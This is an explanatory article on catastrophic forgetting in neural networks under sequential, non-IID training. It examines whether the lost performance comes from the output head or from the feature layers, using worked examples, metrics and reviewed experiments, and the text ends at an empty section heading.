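# Catastrophic forgetting under heterogeneous sequential training and the role of the output head

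## What are catastrophic forgetting, heterogeneous tasks and the output head?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data, caused by training a neural network on later, different data. For example, a network that has learned ten kinds of animal and then trains only on photographs of vehicles may label nearly every animal as a vehicle. The effect matters when data arrive in stages or sit in separate places, and nobody can train on everything at once. The loss must come from changes in the network's weights, but researchers disagree about whether the weights responsible are in the final layer, which turns internal features into an answer, or in the layers beneath it.

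### The first reports

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in a network that did addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe it as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two digits, the other four coded the operation, and the output units gave the tens and units digits of the answer. The network first trained on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then only on the sums that involve a two. It still got 57% of the ones right after one pass through the twos, and 30% after two passes. A review, French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after another five,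 and zero by the fifteenth.

The network had enough capacity for all the sums, because it learned them when McCloskey and Cohen shuffled them together. Researchers had expected some interference, but not this much. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget the first, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic". They tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and holding some of the connections fixed, but none of these helped enough.

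Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in a different task, in which networks studied items one after another and then had to distinguish them from new ones. The networks quickly forgot items they had learned well. Their ability to tell old items from new also fell or fluctuated as learning went on, though more study would be expected to improve it. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with prior knowledge and one with an added context signal, but none solved either problem.

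To test how much the networks had really lost, Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the sums network with 16 problems in each set and no overlap between the sets. Correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones, mixed with new sums involving a three. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although the two sets were equally hard for a network trained on both from scratch. So the weights still held some information about the ones, even though they no longer produced the right answers. This does not always happen, as French notes that later work found forgetting without such quick recovery.

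In an early attempt to locate the source of forgetting, Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, attributed nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first simulations to overlap in the hidden layer. Roughly half of the hidden units are active for any given pattern, and two shared active units can be enough to erase the earlier pattern almost completely. But a hidden unit that two patterns share causes part of this interference through its output weights, which new training changes. The effects of hidden-layer overlap and output-weight changes are therefore hard to separate in a network like this, so the finding doesn't quite show that the lower layers are to blame.

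### Body and head

To pull them apart it helps to write the network as two pieces:

f(x) = W φ(x) + b

φ is the body, meaning every layer up to the last. It turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector of d numbers, the features. W and b are the head. With K classes, W has K rows and b has K entries, and the score of class k is w_k · φ(x) + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The row w_k and its bias b_k together are the class row of class k. In McCloskey and Cohen's network, φ would be the step from 28 inputs to 50 hidden units and W would be a 24 × 50 matrix, though the outputs encoded digits rather than classes and went through a squashing function.

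Now let the network train on something new, so that W, b and φ become W′, b′ and φ′. For an old input x the scores change by

f′(x) − f(x) = (W′ − W) φ(x) + (b′ − b) + W′ (φ′(x) − φ(x))

The first two terms come from the head. The last is feature drift, the change in an old input's features, multiplied by the new W. It is equally correct to multiply the drift by the old W and the head's change by the new features, but this gives each part a different share. Attributing the change to the head or the features therefore requires experiments that hold one of them fixed.

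Where forgetting occurs matters in practice because the head can be a small part of the network. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the body produces 512 features, so a head for 100 classes has 51,300 of the network's roughly eleven million weights and biases. If most forgetting occurred in the head, protecting or repairing the network would be easy, because the work would mainly involve those parameters.

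### Tasks, clients and non-IID data

Ordinary training shuffles the data, so each small batch is a uniform random sample of the whole dataset and, on average, changes the weights as the whole dataset would. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Data are non-IID when the distribution differs between stages of training, so that each batch moves the weights towards a good solution for the current stage alone. Tasks are heterogeneous when their distributions differ.

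van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give a formula that covers both cases. An example that arrives at time t comes from the mixture

Σ_c p_c(t) D_c

where the D_c are fixed underlying distributions and p_c(t) is the probability of drawing from distribution c at that moment. Under IID training the probabilities never change. In a strict task sequence one of them is 1 and the rest are 0, until the next task begins and the 1 moves. The formula also allows gradual transitions, and returns to an earlier distribution.

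A client with skewed data fits the same description. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals or phones train a shared model on data that stay where they are. Suppose the clients' combined data are half cats and half dogs, but client A holds 90% cats and client B 90% dogs. Moving from A to B changes the probability of a cat from 0.9 to 0.1, which acts on the weights as a change of task, though a milder one than moving from pure cats to pure dogs. The comparison with a task sequence is closest when the model visits clients in turn, as in some forms of split learning, where the client runs the lower layers and a server runs the rest. It is looser when clients train in parallel and a server averages their weights, since a task sequence has no averaging step. Even then, each client's training pulls the model towards that client's mixture.

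### Three settings on one dataset

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. Split CIFAR-100 divides these into ten tasks of ten classes each, and the network trains on the tasks one after another. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings, which differ in what counts as a right answer at test time.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the image and the number of its task, and only has to choose among that task's ten classes. Guessing scores 10%. In class-incremental learning, it receives the image alone and must choose among all the classes so far. By the end there are 100 classes, and guessing scores 1%. The network therefore has to distinguish classes it never saw together, such as apple in task 1 and bus in task 7. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this as very challenging for deep networks, especially when they are not allowed to store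 old examples.

Domain-incremental learning keeps the same classes while the inputs change. Split CIFAR-100 fits this definition only artificially, by assigning the first class of every task to output 1, the second to output 2, and so on, so that each output covers ten unrelated categories. More natural examples are recognizing the same objects indoors and then outdoors, or making the same diagnoses at two hospitals with different scanners.

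The head usually changes with the setting. A single-head network has one output layer in which all classes compete. This layer has 100 rows for class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 and ten shared rows for the domain-incremental version. A multi-head network has a separate output layer for each task, f_t(x) = W_t φ(x) + b_t, and needs the task number to select the right one. Van de Ven and colleagues followed standard practice by using multi-head outputs for the task-incremental setting and single-head outputs for the other two. A gap between task-incremental and class-incremental results therefore reflects both an easier question at test time and a different head during training.

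How the head is trained and which scores are compared at test time are separate choices. One can train a single head of 100 rows and, at test time, ignore the 90 scores that belong to other tasks. The test is then as easy as with a multi-head network, but the training differs. With the usual loss over all 100 classes, every vehicle image in a later task pushes down the scores of the old animal classes and so changes their rows, which doesn't happen in a multi-head network.

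### Measuring forgetting

Researchers measure forgetting from a table of accuracies. Let A(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. With three tasks and invented figures, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 60 | 88 | |
| After training on task 3 | 40 | 70 | 86 |

The forgetting of task j after the last task T is A(j,j) − A(T,j), the accuracy right after learning minus the accuracy at the end. For task 1 that is 90 − 40 = 50 points and for task 2 it is 88 − 70 = 18, an average of 34. Task 3 has had no chance to fade, so it does not count. Backward transfer is the same average with the sign turned round:

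BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} [A(T,j) − A(j,j)] = (−50 − 18)/2 = −34

A positive value would mean that training on later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones, which is rare. The sign convention varies between papers. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, write a loss as a positive number, while Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, write it as a negative one. Lanzillotta and colleagues also fill in the table twice, once with accuracy at the network's own output and once with the accuracy of a linear probe, which is a new linear head trained on the frozen features with old-task data. A drop in the first is shallow forgetting, and a drop in the second is deep forgetting.

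A low forgetting score can mislead. A network that reaches only 50% on a task and stays there has forgotten nothing, and it is still worse at that task than one that fell from 88% to 70%. This matters a good deal for methods that freeze part of the network, because they can buy stability by learning less. Hess and colleagues therefore also divide the loss by what the network gained in the first place:

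[A(j,j) − A(T,j)] / [A(j,j) − A(j−1,j)]

If accuracy on each task was 10%, the guessing rate, just before training on it, then task 1 in the table lost 50 of the 80 percentage points it had gained, or about 63%, and task 2 lost 18 of 78, or about 23%.

In class-incremental evaluation, the test also gets harder with every task, because the network chooses among ten classes after task 1 and among 100 after task 10. Some of the drop in accuracy would therefore occur even if later training had not damaged the network's weights. Hess and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose only among the classes of the task being tested.

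### Remedies, and interventions that locate the damage

Replay, one of two general remedies used in most experiments on forgetting, mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training so that the old data again influences the weight updates. Murre tested an early form by training a small network on a few randomly chosen old patterns along with each new one, which removed most of the interference.

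Weight regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used version, minimises L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)², where θ* holds the weights after the old task, F_i estimates how important weight i was to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both normally act on the head and body together, so their success is little evidence of which one the forgetting was in. Four other interventions treat the head and body differently. Papers and discussions often conflate these four under phrases like "freezing the classifier", although they are used to answer different questions.

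| Intervention | What still trains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the whole head | The body | Does the network still forget when no head weight can move, and can the body learn new tasks to suit a fixed head? |
| Fix only the rows of old classes | The body and the rows of new classes | How much of the loss comes from overwriting the old rows themselves? |
| Fix the body while the head trains | The head | How much does the network forget when the features cannot drift? |
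| Give each task its own head | The body and the current task's head | How much of the loss comes from classes of different tasks competing in one output layer? |

Fixing the whole head requires setting the rows for all 100 classes before training starts, with random or designed values, and the body must learn features that fit them. Fixing only the old rows is a much weaker measure. If the apple row gives an old apple image a score of 3 and the new bus row learns to give it 5, the network predicts "bus" even though the apple row hasn't changed. Fixing only the old rows doesn't apply in the domain-incremental setting, because no class ever becomes old.

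Freezing the body removes drift, so any remaining forgetting comes from the head. But new tasks must then use features learned for something else, which can lower their accuracy, so results should include the accuracies A(j,j) alongside the forgetting.

Separate heads isolate the body differently. Once task 1 is over, its head is no longer trained, so any later drop in performance on task 1 must come from changes in the body. The features may still contain the information that separates the old classes but no longer match the unchanged head. A linear probe can distinguish this mismatch from a loss of the information itself.

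## How can the head forget when the features stay the same?

If training stops updating the body after the first task, every old input keeps the same features, and a linear probe would separate the old classes as well as before. The head can still forget them because the usual training rule changes every class's row of weights on every example, including the rows for classes that no longer appear.

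### How one example changes every row

Let z = φ(x) be the features of a training example and s_i = w_i · z + b_i its score for class i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If the right answer is class y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which equals −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j). Its derivative with respect to s_i is p_i for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the right one. Multiplying by z gives the gradient for the row, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes these changes:

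w_y ← w_y + η(1 − p_y) z

w_i ← w_i − η p_i z, for every other class i

The biases change by the same factors, without the z.

When the data arrive shuffled, these pushes roughly balance. Cat examples push the "cat" row up, and all other examples push it down a little. If cats stop arriving, only the downward pushes remain. Several papers on replay, among them *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023), *PCR* (2023) and *DLER* (2026), trace a network's preference for recent classes to this imbalance. As *PCR* notes, features are usually non-negative because the body commonly ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each new example then lowers every weight in an absent class's row, except where the feature is zero.

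Since the probabilities add up to 1, the new class's row gains exactly as much as all the other rows together lose. The row of an absent class i loses the most at the start, because its loss is proportional to p_i, the probability that the network wrongly gives to that class. This probability shrinks as training on the new class succeeds, but it never reaches zero.

Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, measured this drift in the biases of a network trained on CIFAR-100 with replay. Their loss left absent old classes out of the competition on incoming examples, but replayed examples of other classes still pushed their biases down. Whenever a class was missing from both the incoming and the replayed examples, its bias fell, and it fell further over longer absences, from an average of 0.0019 over one to four steps to 0.0093 over 33 steps or more. Dai and colleagues don't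 treat these small shifts as proof of an effect on accuracy. The argument about signs also applies only to the bias, because the body was training too, and a change in the features can raise a class's score while its bias falls.

### A three-class example

Suppose a head has two input features, no biases and two known classes, with weight rows A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2). A new class C is added, and its row starts at (0, 0). The learning rate is 1, and training repeats a single example of C with features z = (1, 1). An old example of class A has the features (1, 0.2), which never change.

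At the start, the new example scores 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first step subtracts 0.47 from each weight in rows A and B and adds 0.94 to each weight in row C. Row A is now (1.53, −0.47) and row C is (0.94, 0.94). The old example scores 1.44 for A and 1.12 for C, so the network still correctly labels it A. By the second step, the new example's probabilities for A and B have fallen to 0.24 each. This step moves row A to (1.30, −0.70) and row C to (1.41, 1.41). The old example now scores 1.16 for A and 1.69 for C, so the network labels it C.

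Now repeat the exercise with rows A and B fixed, so that only row C can learn. These are the scores of the old A-example in both versions:

| Steps on C | A, all rows train | C, all rows train | A, rows A and B fixed | C, rows A and B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

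Freezing the old rows delays the error by one step but doesn't prevent it. It also makes row C grow more. Rows A and B still give the new example a score of 2, so p_C stays lower and the term 1 − p_C, which drives row C's growth, stays larger.

If A and B are the only possible outputs, the old example stays correctly classified even when all the rows train. Its score for A stays 1.6 higher than its score for B throughout training, because each step on the new example lowers both rows equally. This depends on the symmetry of the example. A new example with features (1, 0) is more similar to A than to B, so it lowers row A more, and a single step on it cuts the gap from 1.6 to about 0.92.

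So changes to the old rows and competition from new classes are separate causes of forgetting, and either can act without the other.

### Weight modification, interference and projection drift

*Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Lesort, George and Rish, 2022) names these causes and adds a third. In weight modification, training changes the rows of past classes. In interference, the row of a new class gives high scores to inputs of an old class, because the head learned the new row without old examples for comparison. Projection drift is the paper's term for feature drift. Most of its experiments use a frozen pretrained body, which removes drift and leaves the head as the only part that can forget.

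When the body also trains, competition in the head can cause its features to drift. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, derived how a new task changes the body's internal encoding when old and new classes share one head. Each old class adds a term to this change. Where new inputs activate a pattern that an old class relies on, the term alters the encoding of that pattern so that the old class scores lower. Under cross-entropy, the term shrinks as p_i shrinks, as does the change to the old row.

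Lesort and colleagues also split a score into parts that can go wrong separately:

s_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos(angle between w_i and z) + b_i

For a given input, the feature length ‖z‖ is the same for every class, so a class can score highest by having a longer row, a smaller angle between its row and the features, or a larger bias. A longer row or a larger bias can favour a class on a wide range of inputs, whether or not those inputs resemble the class.

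They found this favouritism after training on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, as five tasks of two classes each. The last task's two classes had clearly longer rows and larger biases than the others. The imbalance in the biases came mainly from changes to the biases of the previous task's two classes. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern in networks that keep a small memory of old examples, with much larger average head weights for new classes than for old ones.

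The imbalance is only part of the problem, so rescaling a few numbers would not fully repair the head. When Lesort and colleagues removed the biases from an ordinary linear head, accuracy did not improve. Earlier work had reduced forgetting by correcting biases after training, so they suggest that the importance of the bias depends on the task. The head in the three-class example has no biases and still forgets.

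Angles matter in that example too. When all the rows train, row C is longer than row A after two steps (1.99 against 1.47), but row A has also turned. It began 11 degrees away from the old A-example and is now 40 degrees away, while row C is 34 degrees away, so C would still win if the rows were rescaled to equal length. With rows A and B fixed, row A stays at 11 degrees, and C wins at the third step only because its row is longer (2.82 against 2), an error that equal lengths would correct. Lesort and colleagues tested heads that ignore row length and heads that keep the old rows fixed during updates, and both changes generally helped when new classes arrived.

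### New classes, and new inputs for known classes

All of this assumes that old classes disappear from the data, but in domain-incremental learning each task brings new examples of every class. Training therefore keeps pushing each row up as well as down, and it adjusts all the rows against each other. Lesort and colleagues expect forgetting in the head to be milder in this setting for that reason.

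The head can forget even when no class goes missing from the training data. A row may lose weight on a feature that mattered for the old inputs, or turn towards the new inputs. Suppose green backgrounds went with deer in the old photographs and go with dogs in the new ones. Training on the new photographs moves weight on "green" from the deer row to the dog row, and the head may then classify old pictures of deer on grass as dogs.

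Lesort and colleagues tested such a case with a sequence of five tasks built from CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories. The network always predicted the same 20 categories, but each task drew its examples from different classes. Accuracy on the first task fell as training went on. Leaving absent classes out of the updates did not change this, as expected, since every task included all 20 categories. A second sequence showed the same household objects in one environment after another, but its test images came from environments not used in training, so it could not measure how much the network forgot about each earlier environment.

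### How far old scores can move

The update rule also determines how much an old input's scores change. If a new example with features z changes row i by −η p_i z, the score of an old input x for class i changes by −η p_i (z · φ(x)). The dot product z · φ(x) measures the overlap between the new example's features and the old input's. In the three-class example, this overlap is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, so the first step lowered the old example's score for A by 0.47 × 1.2 = 0.56, from 2.00 to 1.44.

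Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, build their frozen-feature model on this relation. The whole network trains on task 1, then the features freeze and only the head trains on task 2. They had found in other experiments that forgetting came mostly from the layers nearest the output, which made this a reasonable simplification. One step on the task 2 data changes the scores of an old input x by

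Δf(x) = −η Σ_x′ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′), with Θ(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The sum runs over the training inputs x′ of task 2, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is the error signal on each of them, which for cross-entropy consists of the terms p_i and p_y − 1. If Θ(x) is the list of overlaps between x and all the task 2 inputs, it follows that

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖

The overlap and the errors on the new task limit how much the old scores can change. If the overlap is zero, the old scores don't change.

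Ramasesh and colleagues tested this case with a small network that learned to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses. They froze the features after the first task and rotated the cat and horse features until they barely overlapped with the car and plane features. The network kept its accuracy on cars and planes, even though the head's weights changed a lot. A large change in the head's weights therefore doesn't prove forgetting, and an experimenter who only compares weights before and after training can easily and wrongly attribute forgetting to the head.

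Real networks rarely have this protection in full. When features are non-negative, two inputs have zero overlap only if no feature is active for both. This is similar to Murre's explanation that shared hidden units cause interference. Biases make zero overlap even harder to achieve, because a bias acts like a feature that equals 1 for every input and so adds 1 to every overlap.

The bound gives only a maximum. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives the exact amount for a linear head on frozen features, trained with squared error, that has fitted the old task perfectly. If Δ is the total change in the head's weights, the loss on old task A rises by

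½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

where Σ_A is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the old inputs. This is half the average squared change in the old scores. It is zero only if Δ has no component in any direction that the old features use. If both tasks use some direction and need different weights along it, the head cannot reach the best solution for the new task without losing some of the old one. For cross-entropy, Störk obtains a matching result in which forgetting equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, from the old predictions to the new ones on old inputs.

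### Why partly similar tasks can do the most harm

Overlap is necessary but not sufficient for forgetting in the frozen-feature model. Ramasesh and colleagues give the example of a second task with the same data as the first. The overlap is at its maximum, but training on task 2 continues training on task 1 and so causes no forgetting. The errors in the bound are small because the head already gives the right answers.

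Forgetting is therefore greatest when the new task is moderately similar to the old one. The new examples then share features with the old ones but still produce errors, and correcting those errors changes the scores on the old ones. Very different tasks do little harm because few features overlap, as do nearly identical tasks because the errors are small.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, turned this into a formula by splitting similarity in two. His model is a single linear layer that learns two tasks in turn, in effect a head without a body. The correlation ρ_a says how similar the tasks' input features are, and ρ_b how similar the outputs are that the tasks require. Performance on task 1 after learning task 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than before any training, is

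R = 1 − ρ_a²(ρ_a² − 2ρ_a ρ_b + 1)

If both tasks require the same outputs, ρ_b = 1 and this simplifies to R = 1 − [ρ_a(1 − ρ_a)]². The loss, 1 − R, is the squared product of feature overlap and mismatch. It is zero when ρ_a is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, where it is only about 6%. Forgetting is much worse when familiar features need new outputs. With identical features and unrelated outputs (ρ_a = 1, ρ_b = 0), R is −1, so the network does worse on task 1 than if it had never trained. Unrelated features with the same outputs cause no forgetting.

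Setting the formula's derivative to zero shows that forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only when ρ_b is above about 0.94. Below that, more similar features always mean more forgetting. Lee, Goldt and Saxe, in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), had already found the intermediate peak in simulated two-layer networks whose tasks required the same outputs. At least in these simple models, then, intermediate similarity is worst only when the tasks require very similar outputs. A class-incremental sequence can easily violate that condition. If a network learns dogs and then wolves, the inputs look alike but the required outputs differ, which is close to Hiratani's worst case.

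Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between tasks can either reduce or increase forgetting in ordinary networks. When the first task was to tell two animals or two objects apart, a similar second task caused less forgetting than a dissimilar one. When the first task mixed two animals with two objects, the second task caused more forgetting of the classes that resembled its own. Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so its representations of the two overlap, whereas training on both moves them further apart.

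They tested this by adding a third category, "other", to a two-class first task and filling it with images from classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. In another test, they blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. Blending photographs creates an artificial kind of similarity, but it allows similarity to vary smoothly, unlike a choice between animals and vehicles.

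Other experiments don't find the same curve. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pairs of tasks at three levels of complexity, using networks that learn from rewards. At two of the levels, average forgetting was lowest for moderately similar tasks, and at the third, similarity made no visible difference. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) found that forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 rose as successive tasks shared fewer classes. One likely reason is that a shared class gets fresh examples in the later task, which works much like replay. They also trained the whole network, as the blending test did, so the forgetting in both includes feature drift, which the frozen-feature model leaves out.

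## Which layers change most when a network forgets?

The frozen-feature model keeps the body fixed, but in ordinary training every layer can change. Masip and colleagues note that most analyses of forgetting cover only the layer just below the head, though Ramasesh and colleagues compared layers throughout the network.

Researchers compare layers in four ways. They measure how similar a layer's activations (its outputs for a set of inputs) are before and after the new training, measure how far its weights have moved, freeze some layers while the others train, or reset some layers to their old weights afterwards. These tests measure different things, which partly explains why researchers disagree about which layers cause forgetting.

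### Comparing activations before and after

The usual similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The experimenter runs the same inputs through the network before and after it trains on the new task. The matrix X holds a layer's old activations and Y its new ones, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. Then

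CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when inputs that used to have similar activations still do, and exactly 1 when the new activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the old ones. (An appendix by Ramasesh and colleagues squares the two norms in the denominator. This must be a misprint, because a layer compared with itself would then not generally score 1.)

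Ramasesh and colleagues applied CKA to two kinds of task sequence. The first split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each, with a separate head for each task. The second was a domain-incremental sequence that used CIFAR-100's broad categories and a single head, so "aquatic mammals" might mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. They trained VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, and ResNets and DenseNets, which have shortcuts that carry activations past some layers.

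In all three, the lower layers' activations for task 1 images stayed similar through task 2, while the upper layers' changed much more. The contrast was sharper on split CIFAR-10 than on the CIFAR-100 sequence, where similarity stayed at roughly 0.7 or above even in the upper layers.

A change in CKA does not measure damage, though. If new training swaps the units in a two-unit layer, CKA is still 1, but an unchanged head now applies each unit's weights to the other and may get every answer wrong. CKA can also fall when the classes remain just as easy to separate. In a layer with 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, multiplying one unit's activations by ten lowers CKA to 0.20, but a linear probe can separate the classes as well as before if its weight on that unit is divided by ten.

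Similar mismatches between CKA and performance occur in real networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) connected layers of different networks through a transformation, and some connections that performed well had much lower CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which removing part of a representation cut accuracy by over 15 percent, but CKA stayed high.

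A statistical bias in CKA could also exaggerate the contrast between lower and upper layers. When a layer has many more units than there are test inputs, CKA drifts towards 1 even for unrelated activations, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. A first convolutional layer with 32 channels produces 32,768 activations for a CIFAR image, while five CIFAR-10 classes have only 5,000 test images. Upper layers usually produce fewer activations, so the bias affects them less.

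Ramasesh and colleagues also compared the few directions along which activations vary most. They kept three to seven directions per network, enough to cover 80% of the variance in the final layer. After training on task 2, the upper layers' activations for task 1 images overlapped more with the main directions for task 2 than with the earlier main directions for task 1. They call this erasure of the task 1 subspace. "Erasure" may be too strong, because the directions they left out could still separate the old classes.

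Replay and two forms of weight regularisation all kept the upper layers more similar to their earlier state. With replay, the top layers represented the two tasks in more separate directions, while with weight regularisation the tasks still shared directions. The greater similarity in the upper layers fits the view that changes there cause forgetting, but doesn't establish it, since these methods affect the whole network.

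### Freezing and resetting layers

In the freezing test, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on task 1, froze a block of layers starting from the input, and trained the rest on task 2. Freezing the lowest layers hardly reduced accuracy on task 2, so the features these layers had learned for task 1 also worked well enough for task 2. This shows that the lower layers didn't need to change. But because the test measures how well the network learns task 2, it doesn't show whether changes to those layers, when they aren't frozen, contribute to forgetting task 1.

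Ramasesh and colleagues tested forgetting directly with a reset test. After training a network on task 2, they returned a block of layers to their values from the end of task 1 and measured task 1 accuracy again. Resetting the highest layers raised this accuracy much more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

The 2020 version of the paper specifies that the resets started from the highest layer "excluding the task output head". In the split CIFAR-10 networks, the task 1 head took no part in task 2, so there was nothing in it to reset. Changes below the head therefore caused all of the loss in task 1 accuracy, which in one set of runs fell from 86.9% to 47.5% for the DenseNet and from 79.7% to 58.8% for the VGG.

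The result is therefore evidence that forgetting occurs in the upper layers of the network body, though it's easy to misread as evidence that it occurs in the head. Resets in the single-head CIFAR-100 networks could have tested the head, but the paper reports resets only for split CIFAR-10. Its frozen-feature model, in which only the head trains, goes beyond what these experiments show. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) incorrectly describes the paper as a study of transformers that found intermediate layers most susceptible. The paper studied VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks and found that the upper layers were most affected.

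The head can still contribute to damage in the body. When task 2 begins, its new head has random weights, and the error signal reaches the body through them. Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new head for up to five epochs (passes through the data) before training the rest of the network. All three types of network then forgot less of task 1, and their performance on task 2 barely dropped.

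Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, reversed part of the change in every hidden weight matrix instead of resetting whole layers. They split each matrix into modes, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In a random matrix, the strengths fall within a predictable range. Training pushes the strengths of some modes outside that range, and Kallel and colleagues selected these outlying modes.

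Three networks were each trained on four tasks in sequence: a small network on robot-arm skills, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and the language model GPT-2 on different kinds of text. Undoing the part of a later task's weight change that involved the outlying modes lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing changes that involved the same number of randomly chosen other modes helped far less.

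The heads did not change during this repair, so changes in the hidden layers caused at least part of the forgetting. As in the split CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the design limited how much the head could forget. The robot network and the ResNet had a separate head for each task. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both its input layer and its head, and Kallel and colleagues kept that matrix fixed from the second task on.

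### How far the weights move

The head looks much worse in single-head networks that keep receiving new classes. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?*, measured the movement of each group of parameters ℓ between one task and the next:

C_ℓ = (1/|θ_ℓ|) ‖θ_ℓ(task t+1) − θ_ℓ(task t)‖₁

A layer's change here is the average absolute change per parameter, taken at the same epoch of both tasks. In class-incremental training, the last layer changed most in a small fully connected network and in VGG-11. In ResNet-18, the batch normalisation means and variances changed most. The ranking was the same on medical images and with replay.

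The result was different when Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PACS, a dataset in which the same seven classes appear as sketches, cartoons, paintings and photographs. The last layer moved no more than the first convolutional layer, and sometimes less. This is expected from the head's update rule, since no class disappears from the data.

Among the convolutional layers, those nearest the input changed most, which seems to contradict Ramasesh and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the layers nearest the input respond directly to changes in the images, while upper layers combine patterns in ways that stay useful.

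The size of the weights may offer a simpler explanation. The measure uses absolute change, and common ways of initialising a network give larger weights to units with fewer inputs. In VGG-11, a unit in the first convolution has 27 inputs and one in the last has 4,608, so the initial weights in the first are typically about 13 times larger. The same percentage change would therefore appear about 13 times larger in the first layer. Means and variances are on a different scale, so they are hard to compare with weights.

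The later layers sometimes change most. *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) trained image segmentation networks to learn new content and then forget other content, and most of the parameter updates fell in the later layers.

Distance also says little about damage unless one knows how sensitive the old task is to each layer. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, approximate the rise in the old task's loss as

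½ Σ_ℓ Δθ_ℓᵀ H_ℓ Δθ_ℓ

where Δθ_ℓ is the change in layer ℓ's weights and H_ℓ, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the old loss curves as those weights change. If s_ℓ is the largest curvature in any direction, moving the layer a distance d costs at most ½ s_ℓ d². In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, s_ℓ was 3,167 for the first stage and 23.5 for the head. The head would have to move about 11.6 times as far to reach the same maximum damage.

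This order may not hold for every network. Moser and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and found that it forgot more when they penalised changes less in its upper layers than in its lower ones. They take this to mean that the upper layers were more sensitive. The same change in the head may therefore cause much more forgetting in one network than in another.

### Why the freezing results differ

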